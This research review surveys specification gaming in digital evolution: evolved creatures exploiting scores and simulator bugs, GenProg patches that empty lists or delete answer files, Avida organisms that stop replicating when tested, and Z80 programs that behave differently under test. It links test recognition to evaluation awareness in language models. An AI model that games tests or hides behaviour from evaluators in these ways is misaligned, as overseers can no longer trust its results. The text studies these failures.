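Most of the well-known cases come from the anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues gathered. The organisers sent a call to digital-evolution mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32, which represent the work of more than 50 researchers. The contributors described their own experiments and became co-authors. The organisers then sorted the stories into four categories:

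- **Misspecified fitness functions:** the score measures something other than what the experimenter wants.
- **Unintended debugging:** a high score depends on a bug that nobody knew about, usually in a simulator.
- **Exceeded expectations:** the solution is legitimate but better or stranger than the experimenter thought possible. When one team asked for a gait in which a six-legged robot's feet never touch the ground, the search produced a robot that walks on its elbows.
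- **Convergence with biology:** the result resembles something in nature. In Avida, for example, a change to the copying loop made some programs copy their whole genome twice, much as genomes sometimes duplicate in living organisms.

Misspecified scores and simulator bugs caused most of the behaviour that designers did not want. However, the organisers placed some robots that hid their light signals from competitors in the "exceeded expectations" category.

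### Loopholes in the score

In the early 1990s Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving their joints. To breed walkers, he scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movement, but the creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, and some added a somersault to travel farther.

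A rough calculation shows why tall bodies scored so well. If a uniform pole of height $h$ topples about its foot, its centre moves sideways by $h/2$, which averages to a speed of $h/20$ per second over ten seconds. Doubling the height therefore doubles the score. A mutation can also lengthen a block in one step, whereas walking requires several joints to move in the right order.

Sims closed the loophole by first running the simulation without friction or muscle forces until each creature's centre of mass stopped sinking, so a tower had already fallen when scoring began. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* includes a video with outtakes that show some of the failures.

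Peter Krcah later ran into the same problem with jumping. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some produced tall towers that stood still. He then scored creatures by the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, so a tower could no longer score well by standing still. Some of the new creatures scored almost ten times as well. When Krcah watched them, he saw a long pole with a heavy "head" on top. The new score still rewarded tall bodies, because the creature kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

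Physicists working with William Punch searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put every atom at the same point in space. After they corrected their energy model, the next results broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Fixing one flaw in a score is therefore weak evidence that no others remain.

GenProg repairs programs by genetic programming, and its fitness function is the number of tests a candidate passes. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contains nothing out of order. The test writers had not checked that the numbers were still there, because a human programmer would hardly think of returning an empty list as sorting.

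Another experiment scored candidates by how closely their output matched correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores although they were plainly broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code gave full marks whenever the files were missing. In a third project, the experimenters limited candidates' processor time, and GenProg produced programs that used none because they slept forever. Lehman and colleagues report that the experimenters eventually got working repairs in all these cases by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain actions.

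Of these cases, the deleted files are the most relevant to groups of agents. One program's action gave its peers perfect scores they had done nothing to earn. This was not coordination, because the peers did not act differently as a result, but it shows that candidates can affect each other through a shared folder even when the experimenter thinks of them as separate. It also stopped selection from working, because repaired and broken programs now got the same score. Giving each candidate its own copy of the files, and keeping the answers where no candidate can write to them, would stop candidates from affecting each other this way.

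A sound score can also fail because of a pattern in the test cases. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune were studying catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old knowledge when it learns something new. They presented networks with objects, some food and some poison, and rewarded or punished the networks for eating them. They changed which objects were edible every generation, so that evolution could not store the answer in the genome and each network had to learn it during its lifetime.

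Some of the best networks had almost no connections and used little of their sensory input. They scored well because food and poison always alternated, so a network could eat every other item using only the result of its last choice, without telling mushrooms from apples. The researchers fixed this by randomising the order. If each item is equally likely to be food or poison regardless of the one before, the alternating strategy is right only half the time, while a network that has learned which objects are edible does as well as before. This is the same kind of check as running a density-classification rule on a longer ring, and it worked because the researchers had already found the shortcut by examining the networks.

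### Bugs in the simulator

Some creatures score well because of errors in the simulated physics. Sims evolved swimmers, some of which reached unrealistic speeds by twitching small body parts very fast. They gained extra energy from the way the simulator calculated motion.

A simulator advances in small time steps. Sims first used Euler's method, which treats speed and force as constant during each step. The standard example of a weight on a frictionless spring shows what goes wrong. Let the weight have position $x$, velocity $v$ and natural frequency $\omega$ (how fast it oscillates, in radians per second). One step of length $\Delta t$ gives

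$$x' = x + v\,\Delta t, \qquad v' = v - \omega^2 x\,\Delta t.$$

The energy of the weight is proportional to $v^2 + \omega^2 x^2$, which should stay constant. Substituting the new values gives

$$v'^2 + \omega^2 x'^2 = (1 + \omega^2 \Delta t^2)(v^2 + \omega^2 x^2),$$

so every step adds energy. For a slow oscillation with $\omega\,\Delta t = 0.01$, the gain is about 1% after 100 steps, which nobody would notice. With $\omega\,\Delta t = 0.3$ it is 9% per step, and after 100 steps the weight has more than 5,000 times the energy it started with. Euler's method therefore worked well for ordinary movement and failed badly for fast twitching, and selection on speed favoured the creatures that twitched. The system Sims published uses a more accurate method that estimates the error in each step and adjusts the step length accordingly.

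His jumping creatures used a different bug. If two corners of a creature's body touched in a certain way, the collision code threw the creature into the air. Sims fixed this too, and the creatures then evolved ways of moving that obeyed the simulated physics.

Nick Cheney and colleagues had a related problem with soft robots. Their simulator saved computing time by taking longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, on the assumption that small robots are easier to simulate accurately. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. During the long steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision and pushed them out with a strong upward force. Repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, set a larger minimum body size and changed how the simulator chose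 its time step.

Off-the-shelf software can have such faults too. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies*, which describes a re-implementation of Sims's work on ordinary PCs, warns of deficiencies in off-the-shelf physics engines. In the video game NERO, robots that were supposed to learn to walk around walls evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in a commercial game engine and let them walk straight up the walls. Evolved solutions can also depend on quirks of physical hardware. Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit worked only on one chip and at the temperature of the laboratory.

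The vulnerable software can also belong to another agent. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row on an infinite board. One student entered an evolved neural network that opened with a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a loss. Selection had kept the far-away move because it won, and the network contained no plan to crash its opponents.

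Sudden success is one warning sign of a loophole. Robert Feldt evolved software for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. He expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied forces too large for the computer to store, so the stored value rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded a gentle landing. Feldt looked for a bug because such good solutions had appeared so early. A loophole that raises scores slowly gives no such warning, and Lehman and colleagues advise experimenters to watch the evolved behaviour regularly instead of relying on the scores.

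### Organisms that stopped replicating when tested

Experimenters sometimes try to block a behaviour directly instead of repairing the score, but this can fail even when the block works as designed. In one experiment, a robot arm had to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. The researchers then disabled the gripper so it could no longer open or close, expecting the arm to do little more than push the box around. The search found a way of hitting the box that forced the gripper open, and the arm then held the box firmly and could carry it almost anywhere.

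Charles Ofria, one of the developers of Avida, was studying how organisms (self-copying programs) cope with high mutation rates. Avida programs can evolve in two ways. They can perform computing tasks that are rewarded with faster execution, which lets them replicate faster, or they can become more robust, so that mutations do less damage. To study robustness alone, Ofria tried to stop the programs from evolving to replicate faster.

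He had Avida pause after every mutation and measure the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, Avida deleted it. This should have kept replication rates from rising, and at first it did, but later they began to climb.

Ofria eventually found that the test environment gave every mutant the same input numbers, while the normal environment supplied random ones. Some programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test inputs. Their measured replication rate was zero, so they passed the test, and they then replicated faster than their parents in the normal environment. This is test recognition, because the programs behaved differently when there were signs that they were being tested.

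The programs needed only an instruction whose effect depended on the input; nothing in them represented a test or a danger. Any mutant that is fast in the test fails it, however it behaves elsewhere. A mutant that is slow in both environments gains nothing. Only a mutant that is slow in the test and fast outside it both survives and spreads. Ofria's filter therefore selected for a difference between tested and untested behaviour, although he had designed it to prevent any improvement.

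He then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones, so that programs could no longer use them to recognize the test. This helped, but replication rates still rose. The programs now performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and those that passed went on to replicate faster. A program can get this randomness from the inputs themselves, for instance by performing a task only when a number is odd.

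Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. This did not require a separate test because he was now measuring actual replication, and a program can benefit from a faster rate only by replicating faster. The method requires knowing every organism's ancestry and replication rate, which Avida can record.

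In an earlier account in the magazine Discover (2005), the organisms stop processing numbers when tested, whereas in the later collection they stop replicating. The filter would have passed them in either case, because an organism that does no tasks earns no extra speed. But organisms that stop replicating in the test would be easier to spot, because those that merely do no tasks look like ordinary slow programs.

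### Why occasional compliance can pay

A simple model shows how a program can gain from a gamble that often kills it. The numbers are only an illustration and do not come from Ofria's data. Suppose a mutant performs the forbidden task half the time and faces one test, which it passes with probability 0.5. If it passes, it grows 1.5 times as fast as its rivals. Relative to a rival that always passes, its expected numbers after $t$ generations are

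$$0.5 \times 1.5^t.$$

This is 0.75 after one generation and $0.5 \times 1.5^2 = 1.125$ after two. The mutant is ahead on average by the second generation, even though half of all such mutants died at the start.

The model also shows how the gap between tests affects what evolves. Let $q$ be the share of the time that a mutant performs the task, and suppose that performing it all the time would double its growth. The mutant passes with probability $1 - q$ and then grows by a factor of $1 + q$ per generation relative to its rivals, so after $t$ generations its expected relative numbers are

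$$(1-q)(1+q)^t.$$

The best value of $q$ is $(t-1)/(t+1)$. The most successful mutants perform the task a third of the time if two generations pass between tests, and about 82% of the time if ten pass. Rarer tests therefore favour mutants that break the rule more often.

Testing in every generation works in this example, because the expected growth per generation is $(1-q)(1+q) = 1 - q^2$, which is below 1 for any mutant that performs the task at all. It can fail if the task increases growth by more. If performing the task all the time tripled growth instead of doubling it, a mutant that performed it a quarter of the time would pass with probability 0.75 and grow by a factor of 1.5. Its expected growth would be $0.75 \times 1.5 = 1.125$ per generation, so it would spread despite being tested every time. To tell whether a test that catches only some mutants is enough, a tester needs to know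 how much the task increases growth as well as how often the test catches them.

The calculation assumes that the test is the only thing holding the mutant back and that each test is independent of the last. It does not explain how the first such mutant arises. It also concerns evolved programs, where selection acts through deaths and copying. Whether the evaluation awareness that researchers study in language models has a similar origin is a separate question.

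### What anecdotes can establish

Even if every one of these stories is true, the collection cannot show how common surprises are in digital evolution, so a sceptic could still doubt that they matter much. The organisers chose 32 striking cases from 90 submissions, all from people who had something surprising to report, and nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened. Lehman and colleagues infer that surprise is common from the number and variety of the stories, but they also suggest a survey of researchers as future work.

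The ordinary research literature is no better as a source of rates, because it errs in the other direction. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually report the final, successful experiment as though it were the only one. A researcher who fixes a broken fitness function and then gets good results will probably leave the broken version out of the paper.

A single well-checked case can still refute a claim that something cannot happen, however rare it turns out to be. Until Ofria's experiment, it was reasonable to think that deleting every improved mutant would stop improvement. A case can also show how a failure occurs, particularly when the experimenter removes a suspected cause and the behaviour changes. Randomising the order of food and poison solved the problem in Ellefsen's experiment, which is good evidence that the networks had relied on the order. Randomising the inputs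 in Ofria's experiment reduced the problem but didn't end it, which suggested a second cause.

But one case doesn't show how likely test recognition is. Neither account of Ofria's experiment reports how many populations evolved it, or after how many generations. A developer cannot use the experiment to estimate the chance that a particular test will fail, or to decide whether test recognition deserves more attention than simulator bugs.

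Program repair researchers can measure how often loopholes like this occur instead of relying on anecdotes, because they now distinguish a plausible patch, which passes all the tests, from a correct one, which fixes the bug. *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (2025) defines precision as the number of bugs with a correct patch divided by the number with a plausible one. Two authors inspected every plausible patch by hand and counted it as correct only if it did the same thing as the developer's fix. An empty-list "repair" would be plausible but incorrect, so it would lower the precision.

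Such checks confirmed that the GenProg cases were not isolated. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) summarises a study of patches from GenProg and two related tools. The study found far more plausible patches than correct ones, and most of the plausible patches amounted to deleting some of the program's functions. The researchers then built Kali, a repair tool that could only delete. According to *Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* (2020), the incorrect patches often introduced security flaws or removed functions that users needed.

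The share of incorrect patches varies with the sample. One set of 139 plausible patches from five repair tools contained 110 incorrect ones, or 79%. *E-APR* (2020) mentions a collection of more than 67,000 patches, of which only 900 were judged correct. Those 900 fixed just 20 bugs, so a few bugs with many patches can dominate the count. Neither figure gives a general failure rate for evolution, because the rate depends on the tools, bugs and tests. In an experiment on 998 bugs, GenProg and another tool produced better patches when the tests covered more of the program, and the bad patches often broke functions that the tests barely covered.

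The problem also occurs outside evolution. In another comparison in the same literature, most of the repair tools' patches failed tests that the tools had not seen. Patches by novice programmers did about as badly, with no statistically significant difference. This suggests that much of the problem comes from incomplete tests, which mislead anyone who aims only to pass them.

Researchers have also built automatic checks that use more than the test score. The method in *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (2017) compares how a program runs before and after a patch, and flags a patch as likely incorrect if it greatly changes runs that were already correct. It rejected 62 of the 110 incorrect patches and none of the correct ones. The other 48 incorrect patches passed both the tests and this check. When applied to patches written by people, the method rejected some good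 ones, because a legitimate fix can also greatly change how a program runs.

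## Selection by survival: programs that copy, exploit and cooperate

Each loophole described so far depended on a score or test written by an experimenter. Selection by survival needs neither, but the experimenter still has to decide how much memory is available, how programs share the processor, and what one program can do to another. Changing one of these rules can determine whether programs exploit each other.

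### Parasites and defences in Tierra

Tierra's programs live in a block of memory that holds about 60,000 instructions. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes how Ray put a single hand-written program into this memory. This ancestor was 80 instructions long and could only copy itself. The system gives every program short turns on a processor, and random bit flips supply variation. When memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs. It generally deletes the oldest first, but a program whose instructions cause errors moves up the queue.

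A Tierran program can read and run any other program's code, but it can write only to its own memory and to a block it has reserved for its offspring. Ray wanted this write protection because programs in the game Core War destroy each other on contact.

Parasites depend on this mixture of protection and access. Programs in Tierra find pieces of code by searching memory for short patterns of 0s and 1s. The ancestor marks the start of its copying routine with 1100 and its own end with 1110. If a mutation flips the third digit of the first marker, the program finds an end marker too early and measures its length as 45 instructions instead of 80. Its offspring are then 45 instructions long and lack a copying routine. They cannot reproduce alone, but their search for the missing routine continues into neighbouring memory, typically for 200 to 400 instructions. If an intact program lies within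 that range, they use its routine to copy themselves.

Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. They did not harm their hosts directly, but they competed with them for memory, and a parasite's 45 instructions took less time to copy than a host's 80. Parasites could not replace the hosts completely. When hosts became scarce, most parasites were too far from a copying routine, their failed searches counted as errors, and the reaper deleted them. The hosts then recovered, so the two populations rose and fell in cycles, as predator and prey populations do.

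Evolution produced 79-instruction programs that resisted these parasites. When Ray placed a parasite between two of these programs, the parasite reproduced a little and soon died out, whereas the same parasite coexisted indefinitely with the ancestor. Parasites evolved in turn. Ray tested 15 parasite genotypes, each with 51 instructions, against a resistant program, and one could persist alongside it.

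Hyper-parasites defend themselves more drastically, by taking over the parasites' processors. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine jumps to the hyper-parasite's own reproduction code instead of returning control to the parasite. That code loads the hyper-parasite's location and length into the parasite's processor, which from then on copies the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of closely related programs.

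Cooperation evolved in that population. Some programs of 61 instructions could reproduce only next to similar programs, because each relied on code at the end of its neighbour to pass execution back to its own beginning. Ray thinks selection favoured this because it made shorter genomes possible. The arrangement also allowed cheaters of only 27 instructions, which sat between two cooperators and captured execution as it passed between them. Ray's instruction set has no commands for parasitism, defence or cheating, and all three arose because any program may run another's code.

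Removing the exploiters from such a world may leave a less varied population. Ray started one community with 20 sizes of self-copying program, and after 30 million instructions only the eight smallest sizes remained. When he ran the same community with the 45-instruction parasite added, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite. A tester who deletes every parasite may therefore see fewer kinds of behaviour.

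### Rewarded tasks and random beginnings

Avida, with its rewarded tasks, combines survival with a score. Like Tierra, it usually starts from a working copier that a person wrote, so neither world shows whether copying would arise by itself. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started from random code, set no goal, and found that self-copying programs appeared anyway. According to *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026), this happened both in a minimal programming language and in the machine code of the Z80, an existing microprocessor. A copier doesn't have to arise often, because once one exists, it overwrites the random code around it.

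Cicala and colleagues then added problems to solve to such a soup. They divided 524,288 random Z80 programs, each 32 bytes long, among 32 grids and gave each grid its own polynomial, such as $n^2 + n$. A program first runs alone on three test inputs. If it computes the polynomial correctly, it is almost certain to interact with another program. If it fails, it has a 30% chance of interacting. In an interaction, the system joins the two programs into one 64-byte tape, runs it from the start of the first program for up to 512 instructions, and cuts it in half again. The system never copies programs, so one that solves its polynomial but can't copy itself is soon overwritten by one that can.

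The first successful copiers consisted entirely of pairs of instructions that each moved two bytes. They left no room for anything else, and the number of polynomials solved fell as they spread. Later, copiers that used a single Z80 instruction to move a block of memory took over. These need only a few bytes, and the number of solved polynomials rose after they appeared. They also survive mutation better, so they took over even when Cicala and colleagues removed the tests, though more slowly. Removing the tests also left every program free to interact in every epoch, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but more interactions should, if anything, have sped up the takeover.

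In a further experiment, the researchers disabled the block-copying instruction and two close relatives. Evolution then produced a copying loop from an instruction that moves one byte at a time. This took much longer, and without the tests it didn't finish within ten million epochs. Blocking one route only delayed the outcome, as it had with the robot arm whose gripper was disabled.

### Programs that copied only outside the test

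The same study contains a second case of test recognition, and this time the researchers counted it. They charged programs for running time in the test. A program that passed after $k$ steps interacted with probability

$$1 - C\,\frac{k}{512},$$

where $C$ sets the size of the charge. With $C = 0.3$, a program that runs for all 512 steps has a 70% chance of interacting, and one that stops after 50 steps has a 97% chance. There is no partner in the test, so any steps spent on copying there are wasted.

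Register D, one of the processor's storage slots, held the input (a number from 0 to 15) during the test but always held 0 during an interaction. Using this difference, some programs evolved to stop early if the register was not 0 and to go on to copy themselves if it was. This remained a minority strategy. Across 800 runs, it became more common as the charge rose, but the correlation was weak (0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

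Unlike with Ofria's organisms, no filter punished the behaviour these programs left out of the test, and they did solve the polynomial. A small saving in running time was enough to favour different behaviour in the test and in interactions. Anyone who watched only the test would have seen a program calculate and stop, but not copy itself over its neighbours. Filling register D with random numbers during interactions would remove this particular cue.

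Cicala and colleagues also built a version in which the computer does the copying. Programs in this version solved more of the hard polynomials, since they could use all 32 bytes for calculation. But across runs they tended to reach the solution to a given polynomial through the same easier polynomial, while populations that had to evolve their own copying reached it through several different ones. Raising the mutation rate in the version with built-in copying did not remove this difference. Although supplying the copying helps an experimenter who wants good solutions, there is reason to let it evolve when the aim is to see how many ways a behaviour can arise.

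### A soup with a prisoner's dilemma

Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026), in *Tapes Together Strong*, added theft to a soup of this kind. Their population consists of 16,384 programs, each 32 random bytes of Z80 code. In every epoch each program receives 24 units of energy, up to a maximum of 255, and meets a partner. The two programs again share a 64-byte tape that both can read and overwrite, but here both run, each on its own processor, and every instruction costs one unit. If they hold energies $E_i$ and $E_j$, the chance that program $i$ executes the next instruction is

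$$\frac{E_i}{E_i + E_j},$$

so the program with more energy runs faster.

The researchers also added an instruction called STEAL, which takes energy from the partner and wastes a fifth of it. The shortest efficient copier they could write by hand needs 11 bytes, so copying uses about 11 units of energy. Suppose a theft takes 16 units, of which the thief gains $0.8 \times 16 = 12.8$. A program's energy then changes over one encounter as follows.

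| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program does not steal | 24 − 11 = 13 | 13 − 16 = −3 |
| Program steals | 13 + 12.8 = 25.8 | 13 + 12.8 − 16 = 9.8 |

A program ends up 12.8 units better off if it steals, whatever its partner does. But two programs that both steal get 9.8 units each, less than the 13 each they would get if neither stole, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. In standard evolutionary game theory, stealing should take over when partners meet at random and cannot remember each other, as in this soup.

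Stealing stayed rare over runs of six million epochs, for every size of theft in the main experiments and also when programs could set the size themselves.

### Why stealing stayed rare

The table counts energy, but a program spreads by writing its code over its partner. Jha and colleagues argue that stealing makes a program less likely to manage this. Theft destroys energy that the pair needs to run, so copying slows down and may stop halfway. Programs that don't steal build up reserves. At 13 units per encounter, a program that starts with 24 reaches the maximum of 255 after 18 encounters with partners that don't steal. If it then meets a program with 24 units, it has a 91% chance of executing the next instruction, and will probably finish copying before its partner does.

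They trace one encounter instruction by instruction. A non-stealing program starts with 200 units and a stealing one with 157. After two thefts, the non-stealing program has 165 and the stealing one has 179. Between the thefts, the non-stealing program writes two bytes over the start of the stealing program's code. When the stealing program next returns to its start, those bytes send it to a halt instruction, and the non-stealing program copies itself over the stealing one.

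A simple calculation gives a limit to how much a thief can take. Suppose it steals $\delta$ units with each of the 11 writes it needs, while its partner does nothing. Each write costs the pair one unit plus the wasted fifth of the theft. If neither has reserves, they start with 48 units between them, and these run out before the copy is complete if

$$48 < 11\,(1 + 0.2\,\delta),$$

which means for any $\delta$ above about 16.8. Jha and colleagues derive the general form of this condition by putting average energy in place of the fluctuating amount, so it is an approximation.

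Constant mutation could also have kept stealing rare by breaking the code for it. To rule this out, the researchers switched mutation off. They put working copiers into 1% of a random soup, independently put the STEAL instruction into 1%, and ran the soup for a million epochs. Stealing programs stayed below 20% of the population, whether partners met at random or only as neighbours. Stealing dropped by about four standard deviations when the size of a theft rose from 16 to 32 units. The calculated limit lies between those two values.

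Another experiment fits the calculation less well. STEAL normally takes two bytes, so it seldom arises by chance and mutation easily breaks it. When Jha and colleagues shortened it to one byte, about a fifth of programs stole on average. The share was 31% for thefts of 16 units, 7.5% for 24, 23% for 32 and 30% for 64. According to the starvation condition, thefts of 64 units should have ruined the thief at three of the four efficiencies tested. Perhaps those programs stole only occasionally, which would keep them within the limit. Theft was "suppressed" only in the sense that thieves were a minority, sometimes a large one.

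Waste is not the whole explanation either, because thieves did not become more common as theft became more efficient. When the researchers varied the share of stolen energy that reached the thief from 25% to 95%, the average proportion of thieves stayed between 17% and 21%, with no clear trend.

Jha and colleagues call a program "cooperative" if it does not execute STEAL while copying itself, and they warn that the term does not mean harmless. Every successful copy in this soup erases the partner's code. In the encounter above, the "cooperator" disabled the other program and replaced it, yet an observer who monitored only the STEAL instruction would have counted this as a success for cooperation.

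### Neighbours and uneven energy

In classical models, cooperators often survive because they mostly meet each other. Here, stealing stayed rare even when programs met at random, as long as every program received the same energy. Restricting programs to their four neighbours on a grid mainly made the copiers more complex and more alike.

Whether programs were paired with neighbours or at random mattered far more when some places on the grid supplied more energy than others. Randomly paired programs remained simple and short of energy, while pairing neighbours allowed efficient copiers to evolve in the rich areas and later spread into the poor ones. The two kinds of population ended up about nine standard deviations apart in energy. A tester who had only tried distributing energy evenly would have concluded that pairing makes little difference to whether the population thrives.

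The researchers also tested a dilemma that takes several steps of computation. Programs could earn energy by adding a private constant to their input (the solo task) or by adding their own input to their partner's (the joint task). If both solved the solo task, each received 5 shares of energy, and if both solved the joint task, each received 6. If they differed, the solo solver got 7 and the joint solver 2. When the system gave free energy only to programs with reserves below a quarter of the maximum, the joint task prevailed and stealing, after a temporary rise, became rare again. But this depended on the researchers letting each program read its partner's input. When programs had to find their own way to pass on their inputs, joint solutions collapsed.

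### Large worlds of neural agents

The programs described so far are at most a few hundred instructions long and are stored side by side in memory. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) applied selection by survival to neural-network agents that move around a landscape. Each agent has its own network of roughly 10,000 to 25,000 weights and no memory. It must collect water, energy and biomass (material that agents need for their bodies and offspring), and it can rest, move, eat, reproduce and, in some runs, attack. A child gets its parent's weights with a little random noise added. Agents receive no reward and no training during their lifetimes. The largest world had more than a million grid cells and over 60,000 agents.

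One set of experiments used a beach, with water on one side and dry land on the other. Agents in the water multiplied at first. Some strayed onto land, failed to find their way back, and died there, which left their biomass out of reach of the rest. In a typical run with agents that had no sense of direction, this continued until too little biomass was left in the water, and the last agent died after about 185,000 steps. In other runs, agents evolved to walk inland, collect the biomass left by the dead, and return to the water. Bejjani and colleagues call this mining, and count it as having occurred if the free biomass on land falls by at least 10% from its peak.

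They ran four populations for each combination of world size and senses, for up to two million steps.

| Width of world (cells) | Mining, with compass | Mining, no compass | Died out, with compass | Died out, no compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
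| 64 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

On the beach, mining without a compass appeared only in the largest world. This is the study's clearest example of a behaviour that needed scale, but it rests on a single run, in which biomass fell by 12.4%, not far above the cut-off. The result also depends on the terrain, since on an island three of four populations without a compass evolved mining in a world 512 cells wide. The evidence that scale makes mining more reliable is stronger. In a larger set of 192 runs, mining appeared at about six times the rate in worlds 512 cells wide as in worlds 128 cells wide, although according to one sentence in the paper's main text, it happens sooner in small worlds. A compass had a much bigger effect, raising the rate about 35-fold.

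Large populations have an advantage partly because they last longer. They are less likely to die out by chance, and more mutations arise while they survive. If mining never evolves in a small world, the reason may be that its population died out too early.

The size of the world affected how much vision helped predators. An attack kills every agent in a small square in front of the attacker. Agents that could see killed between 0.73 and 0.78 others per attack, on average, in worlds of every size. In the largest world, agents without vision attacked four times as often as sighted ones but killed only 0.24 per attack. In one of the smallest, they killed 0.85, partly because they sometimes crowded together, so that even a blind attack hit somebody. An observer who looked only at that small world could easily conclude that vision made no difference to predation.

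### The same programs under different rules

Jha and colleagues used a simpler model to test how much the outcome of a dilemma depends on the order of events. Each of its 1,000 agents either always cooperates or always defects. When two agents meet, one replaces the other's strategy with its own, and the agent with more energy is more likely to do so. Two cooperators gain 2 units of energy each, and two defectors lose 0.5 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gains 3.5 and the cooperator loses 2.

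Suppose a cooperator and a defector each start with 10 units of energy. If they interact before competing to copy themselves, they have 8 and 13.5 units, and the defector wins with probability $13.5/21.5$, or about 63%. If the odds depend on their energy before the interaction, each has a 50% chance. Defectors took over the population under the first rule and cooperators did under the second, although the payoffs were identical. When agents could inherit the timing rule along with the strategy, cooperation took over with these payoffs and also when mutual defection left energy unchanged. It kept a substantial share even when mutual defection added energy.

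A payoff table alone doesn't predict whether exploitation will spread. A forecaster also has to know how and when a gain in energy turns into copies. In the soup itself the order isn't fixed, because programs evolve their own way of copying, so Jha and colleagues regard the simple model as a possible explanation of what happens there.

Other changes to the rules made stealing common. In one variant, the program with more energy always ran first, programs could also give energy away, and those with more than 128 units received no free energy. When each theft took 16 units, stealing spread through much of the population. When the researchers charged each operation to the program whose memory it used, rather than the program that ran it, giving energy away spread instead. They ran the variant to show that selection, not an obstacle in the environment, controls how much programs steal. It also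 shows that the rarity of theft in the main experiments doesn't carry over to every soup with a STEAL instruction.

Removing the STEAL instruction doesn't end exploitation either. In a version without it, where operations again counted against the owner of the memory, programs evolved to run their copying from inside the partner's half of the tape, so that it counted against the partner. A monitor that checked only for STEAL would have missed this. Jha and colleagues describe these strategies as mutualistic but also speak of exploitation.

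The researchers tried free-energy values from 12 to 64 and settled on 24, because with too little energy the programs starved before they could copy themselves, and with too much they had no need to interact in interesting ways. Tierra has a similar setting, the length of each program's turn. If all turns are equally long, small programs have an advantage, and Ray found many small parasites. If turns are proportional to program length, size itself brings no advantage, and in several long runs the population moved to genomes of about 400 to 800 instructions. With a rule that favoured large programs, one run produced genomes of more than 23,000 instructions.

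Even under the same rules, the timing of a major change can vary widely. In Ray's long runs with proportional turns, programs of about 80 instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. The change to much larger programs then took only one or two million. An observer who had seen nothing new after 500 million instructions would have had no basis for ruling out a later change.

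These results support conditional predictions, such as that theft should stay limited if it slows the thief's own copying and if reserves from earlier encounters decide who copies first. An experimenter can test such a prediction by changing one condition at a time, and it applies elsewhere only where the conditions hold. Jha and colleagues single out access as one condition. Their programs can read and rewrite everything a partner contains, and Jha and colleagues compare this to AI agents that share prompts and problem-solving software. Many real systems restrict access to an agent's internal state. Tierra restricted only writing, and its parasites still used their neighbours' code.

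## Signals between evolved agents, honest and deceptive

The programs in Tierra and the Z80 soups affect each other by running or overwriting code. Robots usually can't do this, but they can emit signals that others detect, such as light or radio messages. Researchers have given evolving agents a way to signal without assigning the signals a meaning, to see whether the signals would acquire one and whether they would be honest.

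A signal has meaning only if senders use it consistently and receivers respond to it. A robot that flashes a light when it finds food helps nobody if the others ignore lights, and one that drives towards lights wastes its time if the others flash for no reason. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* describes this dependence as the main challenge in evolving communication, because each trait may be neutral or harmful by itself, so selection can easily remove it before the other appears.

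### Robots with a blue light

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, simulated robots in a square arena three metres wide, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. The food and poison both give off red light visible throughout the arena. A robot can tell them apart only at close range, by the colour of a paper disc on the floor. Each robot can also switch on a ring of blue light without penalty, and its camera detects other robots' blue light from every direction.

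A trial lasts one minute, divided into 1,200 steps. A robot gains a point for each step at the food and loses one for each step at the poison. Each colony has ten robots, but only eight fit around the food, and the robots sometimes push each other away. A robot that attracts others to the food therefore risks losing its own place.

The genome's 240 bits set the 30 connection weights of a small neural network. Its ten inputs are the red and blue light in each of four directions, contact with food, and contact with poison. Two outputs drive the robot's tracks and one switches the light. The weights start out random, so nothing initially links blue light to food.

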